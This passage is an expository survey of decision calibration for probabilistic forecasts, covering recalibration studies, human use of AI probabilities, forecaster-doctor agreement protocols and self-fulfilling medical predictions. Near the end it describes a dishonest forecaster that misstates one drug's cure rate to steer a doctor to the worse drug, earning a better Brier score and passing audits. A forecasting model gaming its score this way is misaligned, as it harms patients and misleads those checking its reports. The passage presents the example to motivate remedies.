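The second test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and networks that other researchers had trained. Zhao and colleagues used 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. The method reduced the gap at 1,000 classes, but by less than with fewer classes. It also needed more rounds and was more likely to overfit. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but got much worse as the number grew. On average, accuracy rose by 0.30 percent and squared error fell by 0.0017. The correction also reduced both the gap and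 the decision loss on deliberately corrupted images, although the researchers had fitted it on clean ones.

A hospital could therefore expect a better budget from this method, and perhaps slightly better decisions. But random loss functions are a poor guide to how much a particular hospital would gain, because the gain depends on how many of its patients have forecasts near its thresholds.

### Forecasts of a quantity

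*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar correction to forecasts of quantities, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values. A hospital might book a new patient if the forecast gives at least an 80 percent chance that the current one will leave within three days.

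The usual standard for such forecasts is average calibration, which requires the outcome to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Threshold calibration requires this separately among the cases where the hospital books a patient and the cases where it doesn't, for every number of days and every probability cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues prove that threshold calibration is both necessary and sufficient for predicted and actual losses to match for all users of this kind. Their algorithm finds the cutoffs with the largest error, splits the cases there, recalibrates each part, and repeats.

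They tested threshold calibration on hospital stays and several other datasets, simulating 2,500 users with different cutoffs and loss functions. It reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than the alternatives did. Average calibration did not consistently reduce the gap, and on a protein dataset it widened the gap for some users. The decisions were about as good as before the correction, so the main benefit was again a better estimate of their loss.

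### Tests on current models

Kiyani and colleagues compared best responding with the minimax rule in experiments on bike rentals and house prices, but they did not first make the forecasts decision calibrated. Their results therefore don't show whether correcting the forecasts would improve decisions.

Three papers from late 2026 apply ordinary recalibration to current "decision models", which take a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. (These models have no special connection with decision calibration, despite their name.) In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three such models from about 0.09 to between 0.037 and 0.047. The paper also shows why the correction needs outcomes from the setting where people will use the model. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of older text classifiers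 on unfamiliar kinds of text from around 0.2 to 0.059 when fitted on labeled examples of that text, but only to 0.10–0.12 when fitted on familiar text.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that scaling reduced ECE for nearly every model and task, but ECE on the social-science tasks was still 0.031 to 0.105. Some fitted temperatures reached the highest value the researchers allowed, which flattens the probabilities of a model whose confidence carries little information. Neither paper's ECE figures measure the bias for each action, so they don't show whether a particular user's decisions improved.

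Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, measured the cost of decisions using 231,521 credit card complaints. The task was to predict whether a complaint would end in monetary relief. Recalibrating a 30-billion-parameter language model corrected its calibration, but the model still did worse than a logistic regression.

### Doing no harm

A correction that lowers squared error can make a user worse off. Suppose the frequencies in the first two rows of the earlier table had been 0.27 and 0.38. Their average is still 0.325, so round 1 is the same, and the doctor starts treating the patients whose forecast has risen from 0.35 to 0.45. Round 2 raises the untreated patients' forecast to 0.27 and lowers the treated patients' forecasts by 0.023, so the forecast of 0.45 falls to 0.427, which is still above the threshold. The forecaster is now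 decision calibrated for this doctor and has a lower squared error than before. But the doctor is treating 100 patients with a frequency of 0.38, who should go untreated, and the total loss has risen from 1,450 to 1,470.

Collina and colleagues describe a procedure that prevents this. It first sorts the patients by the action the original model recommended, then makes the forecasts decision calibrated within each group. In the example, the 100 patients who moved from no treatment to treatment would get their own correction, which would lower their forecast to 0.38, and the doctor would leave them untreated again. Since no swap of actions helps within any group, going back to the original model's recommendation can't help either.

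A stronger promise, called calibeating, concerns how much the squared error falls. A corrected forecaster calibeats the original if

new Brier score ≤ old Brier score − old calibration error,

where the calibration error is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. In the original table this error is 0.0075, so the new Brier score has to be at most 0.2031. The two rounds of correction reached 0.2035 and narrowly missed, because they removed the average error for each action and not the error at each forecast value. Replacing each of the four forecasts with its frequency would reach 0.2031 exactly.

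The simplest procedure in *Calibeating* corrects forecasts as cases arrive. When the original model forecasts 0.35, the corrected forecast is the average outcome of the earlier cases in which it also forecast 0.35. In the long run, this calibeats the original on any sequence of outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) treats the problem as post-processing an outside model, such as one a hospital has bought. However, the average is very noisy for a forecast value that comes up only five times a year, so a hospital with few records may do better to correct forecasts in larger groups.

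Calibeating doesn't protect every user either. Foster and Hart give an example in which one forecaster calibeats another on the Brier score but not on another proper scoring rule, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Since a user's losses define a proper scoring rule, someone who switched to the new forecaster could have higher losses. Complete calibeating avoids this by grouping cases according to the combination of old and new forecasts, and Foster and Hart prove that it works for every bounded proper scoring rule. Collina and colleagues' procedure also tracks the old model, but through the actions that model recommends.

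For a yes-or-no event, a developer may not need any of these newer methods. Gopalan and colleagues show that two classical methods, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm and binning with equal numbers of cases, compete with the best correction from natural families of monotone corrections for all proper losses at once. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits a rising step function to the outcomes. In the original table the frequencies already rise with the forecasts, so the algorithm would return those frequencies and reduce the doctor's loss by the same 100. Decision calibration is more useful when there are many possible outcomes and users choose among only a few actions.

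### Information the model lacks

Suppose 100 patients each have a forecast of 0.30, and 30 of them have sepsis. The forecast is calibrated, but 50 of the patients have a risk of 0.55 and the other 50 have a risk of 0.05. The doctor treats nobody and loses 300. A doctor who could tell the two groups apart would treat only the higher-risk group and lose 225. No correction based only on the forecast can recover the difference of 75, because every patient has the same forecast.

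Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the variation in risk among people who receive the same forecast. Recalibrated forecasts allow the best decisions possible from the forecasts alone, so any remaining avoidable loss comes from this variation. A hospital that only wants better decisions can move its treatment threshold instead of recalibrating and get the same result, as long as the outcome's frequency rises with the forecast. In the original table, the hospital would treat everyone with a forecast of at least 0.35.

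Sudjianto and Burakov calculate how much error remains after recalibration in a simple model where the forecaster weighs the evidence wrongly. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent has a Brier score 0.083 above the best possible. Perfectly recalibrated forecasts pass every calibration check, but their Brier score is still 0.017 above the best possible if the forecaster's internal score has a correlation of 0.9 with the ideal score. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess is 0.063, which is not much better than always saying 50 percent.

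To reduce this error, the developer has to use more facts about each case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest multicalibration as an alternative that takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, since it can correct forecasts separately for groups that the original model treats alike. Training on real outcomes can also help. In the credit-card data, a model trained on a logistic regression's probabilities had the same decision costs as the regression, while one trained on the complaints' actual outcomes had costs 8 percent lower.

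## Users who do not follow the forecast

Decision calibration groups cases by the user's action. So far this has meant the best response, which an auditor can compute from the forecast. But a hospital also records what its doctors do, and a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to choose a different action. Grouping cases by the recorded action is a different test, and the same forecasts can pass one test and fail the other.

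### The computed action and the recorded action

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.3 probability of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and a doctor must decide whether to reserve an intensive-care bed for each. Reserving a bed doesn't affect whether the patient has sepsis. It carries a loss of 4, and leaving a patient with sepsis without a bed carries a loss of 10, so her threshold is again 0.4. At the bedside she checks for mottled skin, which isn't in the model's data. The 500 patients who have it have a risk of 0.5, and the other 500 have a risk of 0.1. She reserves beds for the patients with mottled skin.

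| Action | Patients | Average forecast | Frequency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed: no bed | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Recorded: bed reserved | 500 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Recorded: no bed | 500 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The forecast passes the test on the computed action but fails it on the recorded one, by far more than chance would explain with 500 patients in each group. Yet neither the model nor the doctor has made a mistake. The forecast of 0.3 is the correct probability given only the model's data, and the doctor's decisions cost 2,500, whereas following the forecast would have cost 3,000.

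Testing with the computed action shows whether the forecast is safe to follow for someone who knows nothing else about the patient, while testing with the recorded action shows whether it is still right on average given whatever guided the doctor. The forecast may therefore fail the second test because the doctor chose patients well. If she had picked 500 patients at random, sepsis would have been equally common in both groups and the forecast would have passed, but the cost would have been 3,500.

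A bad model can also pass an audit that uses the recorded action. Suppose a model forecasts 0.3 for patients with a frequency of 0.5, and 0.5 for an equal number with a frequency of 0.3. If the doctor ignores the forecasts and reserves beds at random, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.4, both among patients with reserved beds and among those without. An auditor should therefore judge the model by the computed action, and use the recorded action to measure what the doctor adds. A hospital setting a budget needs the recorded action, because its losses depend on what doctors do. For the doctor who checked for mottled skin, the forecast implies a loss of 3,500, which is 1,000 too high.

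### How people use stated probabilities

That doctor combined her own information with the forecast perfectly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this with chest X-rays, using the combined opinion of five senior specialists as the standard. The AI's probabilities were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists moved their probabilities toward the AI's, which helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain.

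In the model that best fits these data, the radiologists make two errors. They give the AI's probability too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own reading, although both come partly from the same image. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the radiologist and the AI each arrive at 0.8 from the same shadow. The correct probability is 0.8, but a radiologist who counts the AI as separate evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 and arrives at 0.94. Agarwal and colleagues show that the AI would still help people if their only error were giving it too little weight, but double counting can make their decisions worse.

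Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same data by counting correct diagnoses, and found an accuracy of 90.09 percent without AI and 90.61 percent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Narrowing this gap by one standard deviation was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. The result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant when ECE is used instead of the gap.

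Still, other experiments had similar results. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that people benefited more from AI if they had accurate beliefs about their own ability. (The experiment had 732 participants, according to *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.) In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people with poorly calibrated self-confidence were more likely to rely too little on an AI adviser (correlation 0.34), and their final decisions were less accurate.

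People also have to judge how high a probability should be before they act on it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers with its confidence in each and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The AI was right half the time. In one group, the best rule was to accept answers with a confidence above 50 percent. In another, the researchers inflated the confidence, which moved the best threshold to 75 percent. In the first ten trials, the group with inflated confidence accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers, and the first group accepted 48 percent. People got immediate feedback after each trial, and by the last ten of 50 trials the figures had fallen to 19 and 18 percent. People also learned to correct for confidence that was too low. But when the researchers reversed the numbers, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44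 percent of people failed to learn the reversal.

If a developer corrects a model already in use, a doctor who has learned to discount its forecasts may go on discounting them. She would probably take longer to adjust than the people in the experiment, because she may wait days to learn each outcome.

Some systems give advice in words instead of probabilities. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI assistant announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". People moved an average of 7 percentage points toward the recommendation. Those who had been confident of the opposite answer moved most, and those already confident of the recommended answer barely moved. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told people how accurate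 the AI was. The experiment didn't compare these words with a stated probability, so it can't show which would have served people better. But words do make an audit harder, because the auditor must decide what probability they stand for before computing a best response.

### Whether better calibration improved decisions

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts with 150 people who saw forecasts of rain and 175 who saw forecasts of loan repayment. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it barely changed the correlation between the forecasts and people's actions, such as how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity.

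The researchers then exaggerated the calibrated forecasts, because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat 90 percent as if it were 80, the system should report 90 when the calibrated forecast is 80. This raised the correlation in both settings. But a higher correlation shows only that people followed the forecasts more closely, and the exaggerated numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people's final answers were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

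Calibrated forecasts may even be worse for teaching than overly cautious ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, with help from an AI that was 94 percent accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. When the researchers later tested everyone without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no reliable difference between them. A calibrated model that is nearly always right must give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which may reinforce a beginner's overconfidence.

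These experiments therefore provide no good evidence that better calibrated forecasts lead to better decisions. But they don't refute decision calibration, because its no-swap guarantee applies only to people who choose the best action according to the forecast, and none of the researchers corrected the forecasts for the actions people were choosing between.

### Describing the user's response more accurately

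If people depart from the best response in a predictable way, an auditor can test the rule they follow instead. The original definition of decision calibration allows any rule that turns forecasts into actions. If doctors consistently reserve beds at forecasts above 0.3 instead of 0.4, the auditor can split the cases at 0.3. When the bias is zero in both groups, the hospital can still calculate its losses in advance, but it loses the no-swap guarantee.

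Other departures are random. A doctor might usually reserve a bed at a forecast of 0.45 but sometimes not, depending on how tired she is. The quantal response, which Tang and colleagues used to make decision calibration easier to estimate, can describe such choices. In the bed example, a doctor who chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−expected loss) would reserve a bed for 27 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.3 and for half of those with a forecast of 0.4. An auditor can weight each case by these probabilities when calculating the bias for each action.

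But the quantal response can't describe the doctor who checked for mottled skin. It treats her departures from the forecast as noise, which implies that sepsis is equally common among the patients she reserves beds for and the patients she doesn't.

### Calibration within groups the user can see

A more direct solution is to give the model the doctor's information. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within each group on a list. If a nurse records whether each patient has mottled skin, the developer can add the patients with it and the patients without it to the list as two groups. The forecast of 0.3 then becomes 0.5 for patients with mottled skin and 0.1 for the rest. The doctor's best response to these forecasts is what she was already doing, so they pass the test whether it uses the computed action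 or the recorded one.

According to Collina and colleagues, full multicalibration for a yes-or-no event requires about 1/ε³ cases for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 8,000 cases for an error of 0.05, before constant factors. If the developer only needs the average to be right for each action within each group, the requirement falls to about 1/ε², or 400 cases. This doctor's case has four such averages.

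A doctor often can't say exactly what she noticed, but she may be able to say how worried she is. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, propose using her confidence that the event will happen, which she states before seeing the forecast. They assume that a rational user sees more reason to act when the forecast or her own confidence is higher. They prove that in some cases every rule of this kind is worse than the best rule, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

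Suppose the doctor also has 1,000 patients with a forecast of 0.45. Many of them take a drug that causes mottled skin, so her worry about this symptom is misplaced for these patients.

| Forecast | Doctor's own confidence | Patients | Frequency | Forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Low | 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | High | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | Low | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | High | 500 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

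The original forecasts are calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is informative overall: the outcome occurs with frequency 0.40 when her confidence is high and 0.35 when it is low. The best rule reserves beds for the patients in the second and third rows, at a total cost of 6,000. But a doctor who reserves a bed at a forecast of 0.30 when she is worried will surely also reserve one at 0.45 when equally worried. The best rule consistent with that behavior reserves beds for everyone outside the first row, at a total cost of 6,500.

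Forecasts are human-aligned if the frequency of the outcome never falls when the forecast or the user's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. Some rational rule is then as good as any rule based on the forecast and the user's confidence. If the alignment is imperfect, the best rational rule falls short by an amount at most proportional to the largest violation. Multicalibration over the user's confidence levels ensures alignment. In the table, correcting the forecasts separately for low and high confidence lets the doctor reserve a bed whenever the forecast is above 0.4, at a cost of 6,000.

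The 2023 paper's evidence was observational. Across four tasks, people with AI advice did better than the AI alone only in the task where the AI was best aligned, but the tasks also differed in other ways. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card-game experiment with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and stated their confidence that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. They then saw an AI's probability and made a final guess. The AI was calibrated by design, and the researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards players saw.

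When players' first guess wasn't the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. But the least aligned group's AI had the lowest measured expected calibration error (ECE), 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 for the other two. An auditor who ranked the three AIs by ECE would have preferred the one that helped these players least.

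Part of that difference may be because each group saw a different selection of cards. The researchers also recalibrated the AI for the least aligned group, separately for each level of confidence, using data from 302 of the players. This is a cleaner test because it changed only the AI's probabilities. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of best guesses rose by only about two percentage points. Human alignment therefore seems to help, though correcting an existing model may help only a little.

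### Exchanging forecasts until they agree

A single statement of confidence may not capture everything the doctor knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a longer exchange. The model gives a forecast, the doctor replies with her own, and they take turns revising until the two forecasts differ by at most ε. Both then learn the outcome before the next case.

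The protocol requires both sides to satisfy conversation calibration. For each round, we group cases by the latest forecast and the other side's forecast just before it. In every group, the latest forecast must match how often the outcome occurred. In the bed example, the model starts with 0.3. The doctor sees mottled skin and replies 0.5. Sepsis occurred in half of the earlier cases in which she gave that reply, so the model then forecasts 0.5 too, and they agree after three messages.

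The exchange can't go on indefinitely, because each disagreement makes the forecasts more accurate. If a reply is calibrated given the previous forecast, its average squared error is lower by exactly the average squared distance between the two. In the example, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of 0.04, or 0.2 squared. While the two sides are more than ε apart in at least a share δ of cases, each round lowers the error by at least ε²δ. Since the error can't fall below zero, this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that allows 1,000 rounds, so the bound alone doesn't show that the protocol is practical for a busy ward.

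In another version, the two sides exchange only the actions they think best, so the doctor never has to state a probability. They stop when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best, which takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the same example. This bound requires conversation decision calibration, under which each side's forecasts are unbiased for every pairing of its own latest action with the other side's last one. With two actions, there are only four averages to check in each round.

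An algorithm can make any model approximately satisfy these conditions, whatever the doctor does, but the doctor has to satisfy them without help. An ideal reasoner with correct prior beliefs would satisfy them, while a radiologist who says 0.94 when the frequency is 0.8 would not. If the doctor does not satisfy them, the hospital can no longer count on quick agreement. The model's reply is still calibrated given her last estimate, so on average it is at least as accurate as that estimate. A hospital could therefore ask the doctor for a single estimate and use the model's reply as the final forecast.

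Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two sides have combined what they know. Suppose the model has the result of one coin toss, the doctor has the result of another, and the event happens exactly when the results differ. Both forecasts are 0.5, so they agree at once, although anyone who saw both coins could predict the event perfectly. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to explain when agreement is enough. Its assumption, which the coin example violates, is that whenever a rule based on both sides' information beats a constant forecast, a rule based on one side's information also beats it, at least slightly.

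When this condition holds, the protocol can produce forecasts about as accurate as those of the best rule in a chosen class that uses all the information, such as the best linear formula. But the doctor must then meet a stricter requirement than conversation calibration. In each group of cases, she must do at least as well as she could have by switching to any other rule in a chosen class based on her own observations. Both papers are theoretical and don't test whether people can meet these requirements.

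A hospital can also avoid combining a radiologist's forecast with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given the errors they estimated, it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. In the cases assigned to the AI, the recorded action is the one computed from the AI's forecast.

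## When the user's action changes the outcome

Giving a patient antibiotics may prevent sepsis, whereas reserving a bed doesn't affect whether it develops. Many forecasts are meant to prompt prevention. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and if the follow-up works, those patients stay at home and their forecasts look wrong. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts.

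### The outcome nobody sees

Every patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, but the records contain only one of them. The no-swap guarantee fails here because swap regret compares both actions on the recorded outcome.

Suppose sepsis carries a loss of 10 whether or not the doctor has treated the patient, and treatment itself adds a loss of 2. For one kind of patient, treatment lowers the risk of sepsis from 0.6 to 0.2. The expected loss for such a patient is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 with treatment and 6 without it. The doctor reads the forecast as the risk without treatment and knows that treatment lowers it to 0.2, so her threshold for treating is 0.4, as before.

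A model forecasts 0.6 for 100 of these patients. The doctor treats them all, and 20 develop sepsis, for a total cost of 400. Without treatment, 60 would have developed sepsis, at a cost of 600, so treatment saved 200. To calculate swap regret, an auditor assumes the same 20 cases would have occurred without treatment and subtracts only the cost of treatment, which leaves 200. The auditor therefore concludes that the doctor should have treated nobody and reports a regret of 200.

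The definition of a best response has the same flaw. It assumes the forecast is the true probability whatever the user does, so a doctor who applied it literally would have no reason to prescribe a treatment whose only benefit is prevention.

### Why no single forecast can pass

The forecast of 0.6 also fails decision calibration, because only 20 percent of the treated patients had sepsis. No other forecast for these patients would pass either. Let s be the share of them who get a forecast above 0.4.

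1. The doctor treats this share, and 20 percent of them develop sepsis. Their average forecast is above 0.4, so it is too high by more than 0.2.
2. The doctor leaves the remaining 1 − s untreated, and 60 percent of them develop sepsis. Their average forecast is at most 0.4, so it is too low by at least 0.2.
3. At least one of the two groups contains patients, so the forecasts are off by at least 0.2 for at least one action.

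Drawing the forecasts at random changes only s. Randomizing worked against the adversary who controlled the weather only because the adversary had to choose the weather before seeing the forecast. But the doctor sees the forecast before she acts, and the outcome depends on her action.

But randomizing can hide the failure from a weaker test. If the forecaster says 0.40 to half the patients and 0.41 to the other half, the average forecast is 0.405 and the overall frequency is 0.40. The forecasts look nearly perfect until the auditor separates treated from untreated patients.

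The proof relies on the doctor's sharp threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if it equals the probability of the outcome after the forecaster announces it. Such a forecast exists if the doctor responds gradually and treats, say, half of the patients whose forecast is 0.4. Sepsis then occurs in 40 percent of them, and the ECE is zero. But the frequency is still 0.2 among those she treats and 0.6 among those she doesn't, and half the patients don't get a treatment that they all should have.

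Retraining the model doesn't solve the problem either. After the model forecasts 0.6, the frequency in the new records is 0.2. A model fitted to those records forecasts 0.2, the doctor stops treating, and the frequency returns to 0.6. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond smoothly enough to the model. Here the response jumps at the treatment threshold, so the forecasts keep alternating between 0.6 and 0.2.

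### A pessimistic forecast that passes

Now suppose a model forecasts the probability that a patient in intensive care will die, and doctors withdraw life support when the forecast is above 0.8. For one kind of patient, the risk of death is 0.5 with continued care and 0.9 without it. The model forecasts 0.9 for 100 of these patients, the doctors withdraw care, and 90 die. The forecast matches the frequency exactly, so the model passes, although 40 of the dead would have survived with care. (A forecast of 0.5 would have passed too, so a forecaster in this position can choose which prediction comes true.)

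*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a realistic example. A hospital might decide not to offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If a prognostic model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that category, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. ECMO might later improve enough to save them, but the hospital would have no records showing this.

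Doctors made forecasts like these long before they had models. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withhold care because they expect a patient to die, and the patient dies, the prophecy changed the outcome only if full care would have saved the patient. The records look the same either way, so doctors can't learn from them whether the care would have worked.

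A forecaster fails the unadjusted test when its warnings lead to effective treatment, but it can pass when its pessimistic forecasts lead doctors to give up on patients. A developer who used this test to choose between models would tend to discard the useful one.

### Models that stay calibrated after deployment

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when harm goes unnoticed in a simple setting. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, which divides patients into two groups. Doctors then treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, so they treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

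Their main example is a cancer center that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone and wants to give less of it. The center decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.

Suppose each kind of tumor accounts for half the patients. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 percent survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 percent survive with it and 20 percent without. The new policy lowers overall survival from 50 to 40 percent but raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher forecast than one who doesn't,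 counting ties as half. It rises here because the patients with the worse forecasts now survive even less often.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that AUC cannot fall after deployment if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Since only one group's treatment changes, an auditor who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUC means:

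| Whom doctors treat under the model | Policy before | If AUC rose | If AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Their second result concerns calibration. If a model was calibrated on the old records, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment did not change or has no effect on the outcome. The proof, which van Amsterdam and colleagues set out in their 2023 preprint, comes down to one equation for each group:

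new frequency − old frequency = (new treatment − old treatment) × (frequency if treated − frequency if untreated),

where treatment is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that was calibrated before deployment forecasts the old frequency, so it is still calibrated only if the right-hand side is zero. In this setting each action has just one forecast value, so the result applies equally to decision calibration. A model that passes before and after deployment has made no difference to the patients' outcomes.

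An auditor should therefore test on records from both before and after deployment. The pessimistic intensive-care model would have failed on records from a time when doctors continued care for everyone and half of these patients died. But if doctors were already withdrawing care from them before deployment, the model would pass on the old records too, and nobody would find out that half could have lived. A failure on the newer records also doesn't show whether a model harmed patients or helped them. The radiotherapy model would fail because it forecasts 40 percent survival for patients of whom only 20 percent now survive, but a model whose warnings had saved lives would fail too.

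The result does not cover cases where several kinds of patient share a forecast, because treatment could help some and harm others while leaving the average unchanged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work. They also point out that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI after approval mostly by its predictive performance, which cannot show whether a model is harmful or beneficial.

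### Forecasting the outcome under each action

The solution is to replace the single forecast with a per-action forecast, which gives the probability of the outcome under each action the user might take. For the patients in the sepsis example, the probability is 0.6 without treatment and 0.2 with it. The doctor can then compare an expected loss of 6 if she doesn't treat them with 4 if she does, and she doesn't have to guess which decision the forecast assumes.

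Decision calibration must now cover every pair of actions a and b. Across the cases where the forecasts recommend a, the average forecast for b must equal how often the event would happen if the user did b in all of those cases. The no-swap guarantee then holds again, because the average predicted loss is accurate for both actions.

With two actions there are four averages to check. If the doctor always follows the recommendation, she can check only two of them from her records, the ones for the action she took. Suppose the model forecasts a risk of 0.6 without treatment, but the true risk is 0.3. The doctor treats these patients at an average loss of 4, when the average loss would have been 3 without treatment. Her records show no error, because the forecast of 0.2 with treatment is correct.

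Per-action forecasts can be correct even when no single forecast can be. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policymakers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half. In the example, distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur. A single forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections and any other leads to many, so no single forecast is correct. A per-action forecast can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Policymakers given this forecast choose distancing, and few infections occur.

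They also prove that when we know only which variables can influence which others, we can be sure a correct per-action forecast exists if and only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the action. A nurse who checks on patients more often after seeing a high forecast would violate this condition, because the outcome would depend on the forecast even among patients who all received antibiotics. The developer would have to count the extra checks as part of the action.

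### Why ordinary scores still fail

A developer who scores only the forecast for the action the user takes can end up rewarding dishonest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In medical terms, one drug cures half of patients and another cures a quarter, and the doctor uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gives 0.5 and 0.25, so the doctor uses the better drug and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster gives 0.2 for the better drug and 0.25 for the worse one. The doctor then uses the worse drug, for which the forecast is correct, and the expected score improves to about 0.19.

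The dishonest forecaster gains because an outcome with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent chance. It also passes any audit based on the recorded action, because no patient received the drug it gave a false forecast for.

Other scoring rules share the Brier score's problem. Boeken and colleagues consider every rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict can score better than a correct forecast of one that is hard to predict. They prove that, for each such rule, the user could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast score better than the true one, even if the user takes every action some of the time.

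The first remedy rewards the forecaster with the user's utility plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a cure has a utility of 1 and the bonus is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The two drugs differ in expected utility by 0.25, so weighting the bonus by 0.2 keeps it below that difference. The honest forecaster then expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and the dishonest one expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The bonus is too small to make steering the doctor to the worse drug worthwhile, but large enough to make the forecast for the chosen drug accurate. Whoever sets the score must know the user's utilities and the smallest possible difference in expected utility between two actions. The forecast for the drug not chosen can still be wrong, as long as the error doesn't change the choice.

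The second remedy removes the reward for easy outcomes. Of the two terms in the expected Brier score, only the squared gap between forecast and probability reflects the forecaster's error. For an action taken in n cases, with frequency q and forecast f, an unbiased estimate of that part is

(q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

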